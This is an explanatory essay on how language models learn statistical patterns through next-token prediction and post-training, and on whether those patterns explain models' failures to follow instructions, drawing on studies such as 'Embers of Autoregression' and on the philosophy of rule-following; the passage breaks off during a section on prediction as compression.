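# How language models learn statistical patterns from text, and what this means for following rules

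## How a language model is trained, and what it means to follow a rule

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to answer questions and do what users ask. People often give these models rules, such as replying only in French, never revealing a password, or staying under a hundred words. The models often follow these rules but sometimes break them. Researchers agree that the first step of training is statistical, meaning that the model learns which text tends to come after which, but they disagree about how many of the failures to follow rules this explains.

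### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most developers choose their tokens with byte-pair encoding, which Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models*. Every character starts as a token. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the joined pair to the list of tokens, and repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual size of the list at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

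This choice of unit matters for rules. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Barolo attributes the mistake to tokenization, because the input contained a few tokens and no separate letters. A rule such as "avoid the letter e" is therefore about letters that the model's input does not directly show.

Next-token prediction, the task of assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, looks narrow. But a program that can do it also has a probability for any whole text. The reason is the chain rule of probability:

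P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and holds for any text. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001 as the first token, "is" 0.1 after "Paris", "in" 0.2 after "Paris is", and "France" 0.5 after "Paris is in". The four-token text "Paris is in France" then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in 100,000.

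Training needs a single number that measures how bad the predictions are. For language models that number is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(w₁) + log₂ P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log₂ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

In the example, the four terms are 9.97, 3.32, 2.32 and 1.00 bits, and their average, the loss, is about 4.15 bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 would have a term of 0 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 18 here. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

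The model is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the software works out which tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and moves on to more text. Serrano and colleagues compare this to walking down out of a mountain range at night by feeling for the steepest slope with one's feet. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position.

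For a fixed context, a language model minimizes its loss by matching how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Suppose the words "The capital of France is" occur 100 times, followed 80 times by "Paris", 15 times by "a" and 5 times by "not". A model that assigns these words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.88 bits at that point. A more confident model that assigns 0.98 to "Paris" and 0.01 to each of the others has a higher loss, 1.35 bits, because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to the word that came next in the other 20 cases. The loss has no separate term for truth or obedience. If the training text contains a request followed by a reply that ignores it, the prediction with the lowest loss is the reply that ignores it.

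### From word counts to transformers

Some of what lowers the loss is very simple: certain words turn up together. Co-occurrence is how often two words or phrases appear near each other in text. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares that count with what chance alone would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

In a million short windows of text, "Paris" might appear in 1,000, "France" in 2,000 and both in 500. If the words occurred independently, we would expect them to share two windows (0.001 × 0.002 × 1,000,000). They share 500, which is 250 times as many, or about 8 bits (log₂ 250). Knowing that a window contains "France" raises the chance that it also contains "Paris" from 0.1% to 25%.

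In the 1950s, linguists built a theory of meaning on this sort of fact, with the slogan "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Word2Vec, a 2013 method that Barolo describes, applied the theory by training a small network to predict a word's neighbours. Words that appear in similar contexts ended up with similar vectors (lists of numbers).

Counts of this kind lose a lot of information. The sentence "Paris is not in Germany" adds one to the tally for "Paris" and "Germany", just as "Paris is in Germany" would. Word order is lost too, and Word2Vec has a single vector for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money. Counting longer sequences would keep more of this information, but nearly all long sequences never occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of just five tokens, while training collections contain trillions of tokens, around 10¹³.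 The table would therefore have no counts for the new sequences that come up in a conversation.

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes a prediction from the whole preceding text, up to some maximum length. It starts with a vector for each token and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a score for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the earlier tokens into the current vector in those proportions. The model learns how to compute the scores during training. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about deposits differs from the one in a sentence about a river. The words "answer in French" can carry a large weight even thousands of tokens after they appeared, but whether they do depends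 on what the model learned.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how far small transformers' predictions go beyond counting. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model, the standard technique before neural networks, predicts the next token from how often each candidate followed the last few tokens in the training text. Nguyen used a more flexible family of such rules. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". For each prediction by a transformer with 160 million parameters, Nguyen looked for the rule with at most seven tokens of context whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's.

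On unseen children's stories from a synthetic collection called TinyStories, the best-fitting rule and the transformer had the same most probable token up to 79% of the time. On Wikipedia the figure was 68%. The agreement on the stories is high, given that the transformer's own top choice matched the actual next word only 69.6% of the time. But the result is easy to overinterpret, because Nguyen chose the rule separately for each prediction, after seeing what the transformer had predicted, and with hundreds of rules available, some will match by chance. A single fixed procedure, which always used the longest stretch of recent text (up to seven tokens) that had occurred in the training data, agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, since the method provides no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

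The way the transformer's predictions changed during training is perhaps more informative. They first moved closer to the rules that use only a few tokens of context and later moved away from them, while continuing to match the rules that use six or seven tokens more and more closely. The models were tiny even by 2024 standards, and Nguyen thought it clear that leading systems already went well beyond n-gram rules, giving the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

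### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does not behave like a chatbot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, points out that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another quiz question, because quiz questions usually come in lists in the training data.

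Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. It commonly has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, still by predicting tokens. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers in which people, or another model used in their place, have marked the preferred answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

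Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics, code and question answering. The next stage taught the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens, and then the team began post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning, post-training took about nine days on a large cluster, compared with about 47 days for the earlier stages.

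Midtraining can blur the division between a text predictor and an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and written-out reasoning to the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. The released base model had therefore already been trained on examples of instructions being carried out, in addition to those that occur naturally on the web. When a recent base model follows instructions, researchers need to rule out this kind of training as the explanation before they attribute the behavior to ordinary text.

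Post-training changes the model's parameters, but the model still computes a probability for each possible next token. Instructions also still reach it in the same sequence of tokens as everything else. That sequence contains the system prompt (the instructions that the model's operator places before the conversation), the user's request and any documents, with special tokens marking where each part begins.

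The experiments of Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, show the whole path. Their software joined a line of instruction to a question and a note about the answer format, added the markers of the chat format and split the result into tokens. The model then produced a score z for every token v in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turned the scores into probabilities:

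p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary

For multiple-choice questions, the highest-scoring of the four tokens A, B, C and D counted as the model's answer. An instruction can affect the answer only by changing these tokens' scores.

An instruction can therefore change a model's probabilities and still fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B is the correct option and that a model asked for the correct option gives B a probability of 0.94 and each of the others 0.02. When asked for an incorrect option instead, it gives B 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. The instruction has moved more than half of the probability away from B, but B is still the most likely option, so a program that always picks the most likely option prints the forbidden answer. That answer is the learned default, meaning what the model would most likely write without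 the instruction.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

A model that replies in English to an English question satisfies the rule "answer in English", but it would almost certainly have done so without the rule, so its reply is no evidence that the rule had any effect. *Rule following*, an entry in the PhilPapers index of philosophical research, distinguishes between an action's according with a rule and someone's having or grasping the rule helping to generate and explain the action. Output conforms to a rule if it accords with it, whatever the cause, and follows the rule if the rule also helped to produce it. For an instruction to a language model, this second condition means that the model produced the output because the instruction was in its input.

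Philosophers have long questioned whether behaviour can show which rule someone is following. The modern discussion starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's 1982 version. Suppose a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both operations. A rule in the person's head does not settle which operation they meant, because the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way. The answers the person is disposed to give do not settle it either for numbers too large for anyone to add. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's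 Rule Following* (2026), Wittgenstein's own reply is that following a rule means taking part in a practice in which people accept some applications as correct and reject others.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes from this that a language model does not follow rules in the full sense, however well it performs, because people set the standards of correctness, judge the output and answer for it. Fenoglio accepts that on this account no behavioural evidence could count against the conclusion. The account may be right about responsibility, but an operator also has to ask whether putting a rule into the input will change the output, and the account does not answer that causal question.

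Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take a more practical lesson from Kripke: success on a finite set of cases does not establish that a model has acquired the rule behind them. In one experiment, they gave models a procedure for addition, which was to add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, and repeat with the remaining digits. They asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, which require the same procedure, it got 39% of the sums right.

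The other 66 correct sums conform to the rules of arithmetic, but the model did not reach them by correctly executing the stated steps. The remaining 24 do not establish genuine rule-following either, because the intermediate states are themselves output. A philosophy teacher's post, *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, raises this objection to using a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it arrived at an answer.

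There is a simpler test for whether a rule had any effect: change the rule, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes as the new rule requires. Farajidizaji and Raina ran it on five models of the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The same multiple-choice question came once with a request for the correct option and once with a request for an incorrect one. In the same way they asked for the true sentiment of a text or the opposite one, and for the answer to an arithmetic problem or twice that answer. Since a model might miss a question simply because it is too hard, they counted only the questions that it answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. The failure rate is then

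P(correct answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the rate was 95.7% for the smallest model and 4.2% for the largest. A model that picked letters at random under the changed instruction would score about 25%, so the smallest model still gave the original correct answer almost every time, while the largest avoided it far more reliably than chance. The measure is too lenient to catch every failure, because it counts only returns to the original answer. In the doubling task, a model that printed some third number would have disobeyed the instruction without being counted as a failure.

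A changed output does not by itself show that a model followed a changed rule, because outputs also change for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Merely rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. A fair changed-rule test likewise compares the effect of a new rule with the effect of rewording the old one, and checks that the output changed in the way the new rule requires. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings of each instruction and found that the wording mattered most for middle-sized models, between the sizes that mostly ignored the changed instruction and those that mostly obeyed it.

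Passing the test shows that the output depends on the rule, but not that the model has a general grasp of the rule that would carry over to every new case, so it does not answer Kripke's sceptic. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* sensibly argues that we can accept this, since schools test children and engineers test chips without refuting the sceptic either. The post also warns against treating "statistical" and "rule-following" as opposites. People once argued that neural networks would never master language because grammar consists of rules and neural networks cannot follow rules. The fluency of current models means that at least one of those premises was wrong, and the same argument about other kinds of rule deserves similar suspicion.

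Some researchers hold that the more improbable the required output is, the less reliably a model trained by prediction will comply, even if the rule is perfectly clear. Others argue that beyond a certain point a model cannot predict text well without learning the rules that produced it, so prediction training is one way that models learn to follow rules. Still others regard following instructions as a separate skill that post-training has to build, and that is only as good as the examples and rewards developers used.

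## The view that prediction training makes compliance depend on probability

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known argument that compliance depends on the probability of the required text. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues draw on biology, where the problem a body evolved to solve often explains its quirks. For example, our distant ancestors walked on four legs, and the spine we inherited from them contributes to back pain now that we walk on two. Language models develop by predicting internet text, and people then ask them to sort lists, write code and apply rules. McCoy and colleagues expected the training in prediction to affect how models perform these other tasks.

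McCoy and colleagues predicted three traces of prediction training. A model should do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare, better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, and sometimes better when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter. They claim only that some cases are harder for a model, not that any of the tasks is impossible for it.

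### The Bayesian argument

The reasoning behind the predictions uses Bayes' rule, a formula for working backwards from evidence to its likely source. For a prompt and a possible output,

P(output | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output), the prior, is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the prompt. P(prompt | output), the likelihood, is how probable the prompt would be if this were its correct output. When a model decodes a secret message, the prior is higher for fluent sentences, and the likelihood is higher for sentences that would produce exactly this message when encoded.

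In an exact task only one output fits. A perfect likelihood would be zero for every other output, and the prior would make no difference. But a trained model only approximates the likelihood, so some wrong outputs keep a little of it, and then the prior can tip the balance. Suppose the prompt favours the correct answer over a fluent wrong one by 100 to 1, while the wrong answer is 1,000 times more probable as text. Then

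P(correct | prompt) / P(wrong | prompt) = (100 / 1) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 10

and the wrong answer wins 10 to 1. If the model were better at the task, so that the prompt favoured the correct answer by 100,000 to 1, the correct answer would win 100 to 1 with the same prior. On this account, probable text always has some pull, but the pull changes the answer only when the model is unsure enough about how to carry out the instruction.

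Rare tasks reduce accuracy through the likelihood, which is how well each possible output fits the prompt. The model has seen few examples of the task, so it estimates the likelihood poorly and rules out fewer wrong answers. Rare inputs can have the same effect, but only when the model needs experience with that particular input. For example, a model can't work out a public figure's birthday from the name, so it must have seen the date in training.

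The prior concerns what people write, which differs from what is true or possible. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in the word probabilities of a set of mostly small models: how frequent the word is, how often it follows the last few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models do not reliably give impossible events a lower probability than merely improbable ones.

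McCoy and colleagues do not say that a model actually computes a prior and a likelihood. They say only that its behaviour should look as if it did. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this quantitatively. They first measured how probable a model found each possible answer to a question. Then they told the model that a tool or a user had proposed a particular answer, and measured again. For 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, a faulty calculator might report 137. They fitted the results with the formula

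log(final odds) = w × log(prior odds) + evidence

where w is 1 for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. Across twelve models, proposed answers that a model already found likely were more persuasive, as the Bayesian account predicts. But w was below 1 everywhere, and between 0.20 and 0.65 on the arithmetic questions. With a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 1,000 to 1 count as only about 16 to 1, and the correct answer in the example above would win by about 6 to 1. Even with 0.65 it would narrowly win. These weights come from proposed answers and may not carry over to instructions. They do suggest that the plain Bayesian calculation gets the direction right and may exaggerate the size of the effect.

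### Ciphers, reversed lists and acronyms

For their main experiments, McCoy and colleagues chose simple tasks that people can do with a fixed procedure. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The prompt always included the shift and an example.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words, and still less probable ones by then shuffling the word order. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, decoded the shift-13 cipher correctly for 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Reversing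 a list of words takes the same procedure whatever the words are, but GPT-4 scored 97% when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a shuffled one.

The errors are probably better evidence than the averages. In one experiment, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar-looking but odd one, encoded the sentence and asked the models to decode it. When the correct answer included "collaborate with otters", GPT-4 wrote "others", and when it said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed". Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. This experiment comes closest to showing a failure to follow a rule, because the model could evidently decode most of the sentence but departed from the procedure at the word where it required something unusual. McKenzie and colleagues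 (2023), whom McCoy and colleagues cite, had seen the same thing with an even simpler instruction. Models asked to repeat a sentence that contained a typo often corrected it.

GPT-4 could barely decode ciphers with rare shifts, and the prior seems to have entirely determined its output. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities in a shift-10 cipher, it answered with the beginning of "To be or not to be". Other errors are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a "decision" in a "political climate" as one about a "decryption" and a "programming language". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so its general probability cannot be the reason. McCoy and colleagues think that the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding, made related words more likely. If so, the error came from co-occurrence with words in the prompt rather than from the fluency of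 the answer.

To test the effect of a task's frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared common tasks with rare ones that call for much the same operations.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
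| Apply a formula to x | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

A shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3, so difficulty does not explain the result in the first row. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers on ciphers have followed his example ever since. The common formula is the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%). This comparison is some of the best evidence for the theory because the result could easily have contradicted it.

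The 2% score for a shift of 2 and the change of "otters" to "others" both follow from the Bayesian account, but they are different kinds of failure. A model that almost never decodes a shift of 2 lacks the skill, and no wording of the rule will make up for that. A model that turns "otters" into "others" has most of the skill but replaces the correct word with a more familiar one, so only this second failure is a case of breaking a rule that the model could otherwise apply.

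*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the 2024 PNAS version of the paper by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in all but two combinations of model and task. In one of the two, Gemini decoded no ciphers correctly, so its accuracy could not vary with probability. Claude 3 decoded several rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but it still did best with a shift of 13.

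The effect extends to copying, arguably the simplest rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a finding by Niu and colleagues (2025) that models copy a sequence from earlier in the input less accurately when its tokens are rare. Rare tokens also tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, so rarity may not fully explain the lower accuracy.

These experiments do not isolate next-token prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues point out that other ways of modelling text would probably also make a system sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that almost any statistical learner does better on common tasks. They also left post-training out of their analysis, conjecturing that pretraining does more to shape a model because it takes much longer. However, the length of a training stage is weak evidence of how much it affects compliance.

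### Sentence structure and co-occurrence

Models can pick up grammatical patterns from text as well as word sequences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied what they call syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. Questions about geography tend to use certain templates, and a model may learn to treat the template as a sign of the topic. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

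Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model might simply associate Paris with France, whatever words come in between. They further trained OLMo 2 models, whose training data is openly available, on 21,606 factual statements in which each kind of fact always came in its own template. If the association between the two names were enough, changing the template would not reduce accuracy. But the 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the statements correctly in the familiar template and 40% in a template borrowed from another subject. Accuracy stayed at 93% when the researchers kept the familiar template but replaced key words with their opposites, so the model was relying more on grammar than on meaning. With random words in the familiar template, however, the models were right no more than 28% of the time, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

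Shaib and colleagues deliberately put the link between grammar and subject into the training data for this experiment, so it shows that models can learn the link but not how often ordinary training teaches it. They therefore also tested existing models on labelling the sentiment of short texts. When they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones. This gap is harder to interpret because they did not know which templates GPT-4o had seen in training. They instead counted a template as familiar for a given text if the model had already answered correctly with it, and a model that fails with one wording will often fail again with a close synonym, whether or not grammar is the cause. Llama 4 Maverick showed no gap on the same test.

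Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive errors directly from co-occurrence. Their example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. In the authors' terms, the prompt contains two "keys", the short distance and the car wash, and each key points to a "task", here choosing a way to travel or getting the car washed. The prior weight of a pair is

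π(key, task) = (share of all keys) × (share of this key's tasks)

with both shares taken from counts in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances make up 3% of the keys and go with choosing how to travel 80% of the time, while car washes make up 0.1% and go with bringing a car 60% of the time. The weights are 0.024 and 0.0006, a ratio of 40 to 1. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the wrong answer then becomes more probable than the right one by roughly that ratio or more.

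The most important of those assumptions is that, once both keys are active, nothing else in the prompt changes the balance between them (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood favours neither side). Changing that balance is most of what an instruction is supposed to do, so the theorem describes what happens when a constraint has failed to do this. It does not show that constraints will fail. Hu and colleagues also give a less restrictive version, in which the prompt can shift the balance by up to some fixed factor and the shortcut still wins if its head start is larger than that factor, just as a head start of 1,000 to 1 outweighs a shift of 100 to 1.

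Their experiments do show models failing to use what they know. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When models chose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Lack of knowledge explains only some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

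Hu and colleagues did not establish whether frequency causes the remaining errors, because they could not see the models' training data and did not measure frequencies. Instead they estimated each scientist's fame from the length, links and page views of the scientist's Wikipedia article. Every model erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured familiar names. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant association is between a particular person and a particular fact, such as a prize or a university. That is plausible, but they reached this explanation after the simpler one had failed, and nobody has yet tested it against actual counts.

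### The stronger claim that text alone cannot convey meaning

People often confuse this view with the broader claim that language models learn only the form of language, not its meaning. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to predict their messages without seeing the world they are talking about. They argued that it could not learn what the messages mean. A year later, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together probable sequences of words without reference to meaning. Bender and Hanna repeated in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes this line and firmly rejects it.

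McCoy and colleagues call it remarkable that GPT-4, a system built to predict the next word, can decode ciphers at all. They do not claim that models have access only to form. If that were so, a model could follow an instruction only when the right output happened to resemble familiar text.

In August 2026 Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a limit that sounds like support for the octopus argument. They model a speaker who has a meaning M in mind, is in some context C and produces an utterance U. H(M | U) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the meaning once a listener knows the utterance. It has two parts:

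H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part would remain even if the listener knew the context, and the second is what the context would clear up. For a finite number of possible meanings |M|, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone is limited by

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If an utterance leaves four equally likely meanings, H(M | U) is 2 bits and the formula gives a ceiling of 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The limit holds for any system that sees only the utterance, including a perfect learner with unlimited data.

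Cheng and Cotterell tested the formula on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out pronouns, and about a fifth of the lines omitted one. The formula gave a maximum accuracy of about 93% for identifying the intended pronoun. A method that copied the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" when it was missing scored 85%, and models of up to 14 billion parameters did little better.

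The theorem gives the strong claim only limited support. It assumes a single utterance with no context, and it counts the earlier conversation as context. A deployed model has that conversation in its input, usually along with a system prompt. The limit also depends on how ambiguous the text is. An instruction to shift every letter back by 12 places leaves almost no doubt about what the user means, so the limit is close to 100%, and the theorem cannot explain why GPT-4 failed at it. A person who read the same subtitles without the pictures would face the same limit. Finally, the proof allows for the best possible translation from a model's internal state into meanings, but it does not settle whether a system could learn such a translation from text, which Bender and Koller doubted.

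There is also direct evidence that surface patterns do not explain everything models do. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described invented languages with unusual rules to several models, without example sentences. Familiar word patterns often pointed away from the right answer. In these initial results, every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. But Zimmerman and colleagues also found that superficial plausibility still strongly constrained the outputs. This mix of results is roughly what McCoy and colleagues would expect. It is hard to reconcile with the parrot picture as a claim about behaviour, though no test of this kind could settle a claim about communicative intent. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot metaphor fits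 reasoning models especially badly, because they learn from the content of their own output.

### The objection that the models were old or small

A sceptic can reasonably object that this evidence describes weak models and will not apply to better ones, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and OLMo 2 was small even when it was new. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives this objection some support. It trained models of different sizes on text that included, at controlled rates, examples of unusual tasks such as addition in which the numbers wrap around as on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. A task that is too rare for one model to learn may therefore be common enough for a bigger one, and gaps like those in the table above should shrink as models grow.

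McCoy and colleagues reply that better models make fewer errors, but that the errors still depend on probability. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores on ciphers but didn't remove the pattern. The same group's follow-up on o1, an early reasoning model, found weaker effects of the same kind. They also noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run a program. They take this as support for their view, since the program does the work that the predictor does badly. An operator may see it differently, because operators care about whether the whole system follows the rule.

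More recent results suggest that the effect has not disappeared. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight leading models probability problems. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. That gap is weak evidence of the effect, since counterintuitive problems are hard for everyone. The stronger evidence is that accuracy fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems with unfamiliar wording.

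It is hard to say what would refute the view. McCoy and colleagues hold that any setting with the predicted difference supports them, even if models score perfectly in other settings. Under the Bayesian account, the effect vanishes when a model has no uncertainty about the task, so a perfect score never counts against it. Errors that did not follow probability would count against it. The result on famous scientists comes close to an example, at least for the simplest measure of probability.

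Hu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, in which the prompt contains the decisive constraint. DeepSeek V3.2 got 36.4% of them wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Gemini may have had an advantage on the questions about scientists, which the researchers used it to write, but they used GPT and Claude to write and vary the everyday questions. All four models first learned to predict text, so the tenfold difference in how often they give a tempting wrong answer must also depend on something else, such as their size, what their developers put in the data, or how they were trained afterwards.

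## The view that good prediction requires learning rules

Developers train a base model to predict text, but they do not choose the method it uses. Much of that text, such as sums, computer code, records of chess games and grammatical sentences, came from people or programs that were applying rules. Some researchers argue that the most efficient way to predict such text is often to compute the rule. If they are right, a model can learn rules even though its developers trained it only to predict text.

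### Prediction as compression

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. In another conversation that month, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he gave the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. A model that reliably predicts this word in novels it has never seen must be extracting some information from the clues.

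Sutskever thinks of training as compression. This is mathematically justified because a program can use a model's predictions to store a text in roughly as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Suppose the text contains sums whose answers lie between 0 and 999. Each answer takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) to store if the model cannot add and finds all 1,000 answers equally likely, but almost none if it can add. Memorizing the answers would also work for short sums, but there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training collection could contain. A model that correctly predicts the answers to new ten-digit sums must be computing something that gives the same results as addition.

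Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar case in a New Yorker profile, Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). He said that anyone who wants to be really good at predicting the next word has to understand what is being said, so by training a model to do this, "you're actually forcing it to understand". *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a talk in which Hinton contrasted large language models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which suggested "chips" after "fish and" because the phrase was common. A large language model converts words into features, lets the features interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. Hinton calls this process understanding. If understanding means only this, then GPT-4 understood the sentence in which it replaced "otters" with "others",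 and we can't use the definition to determine whether a model has learned a particular rule.

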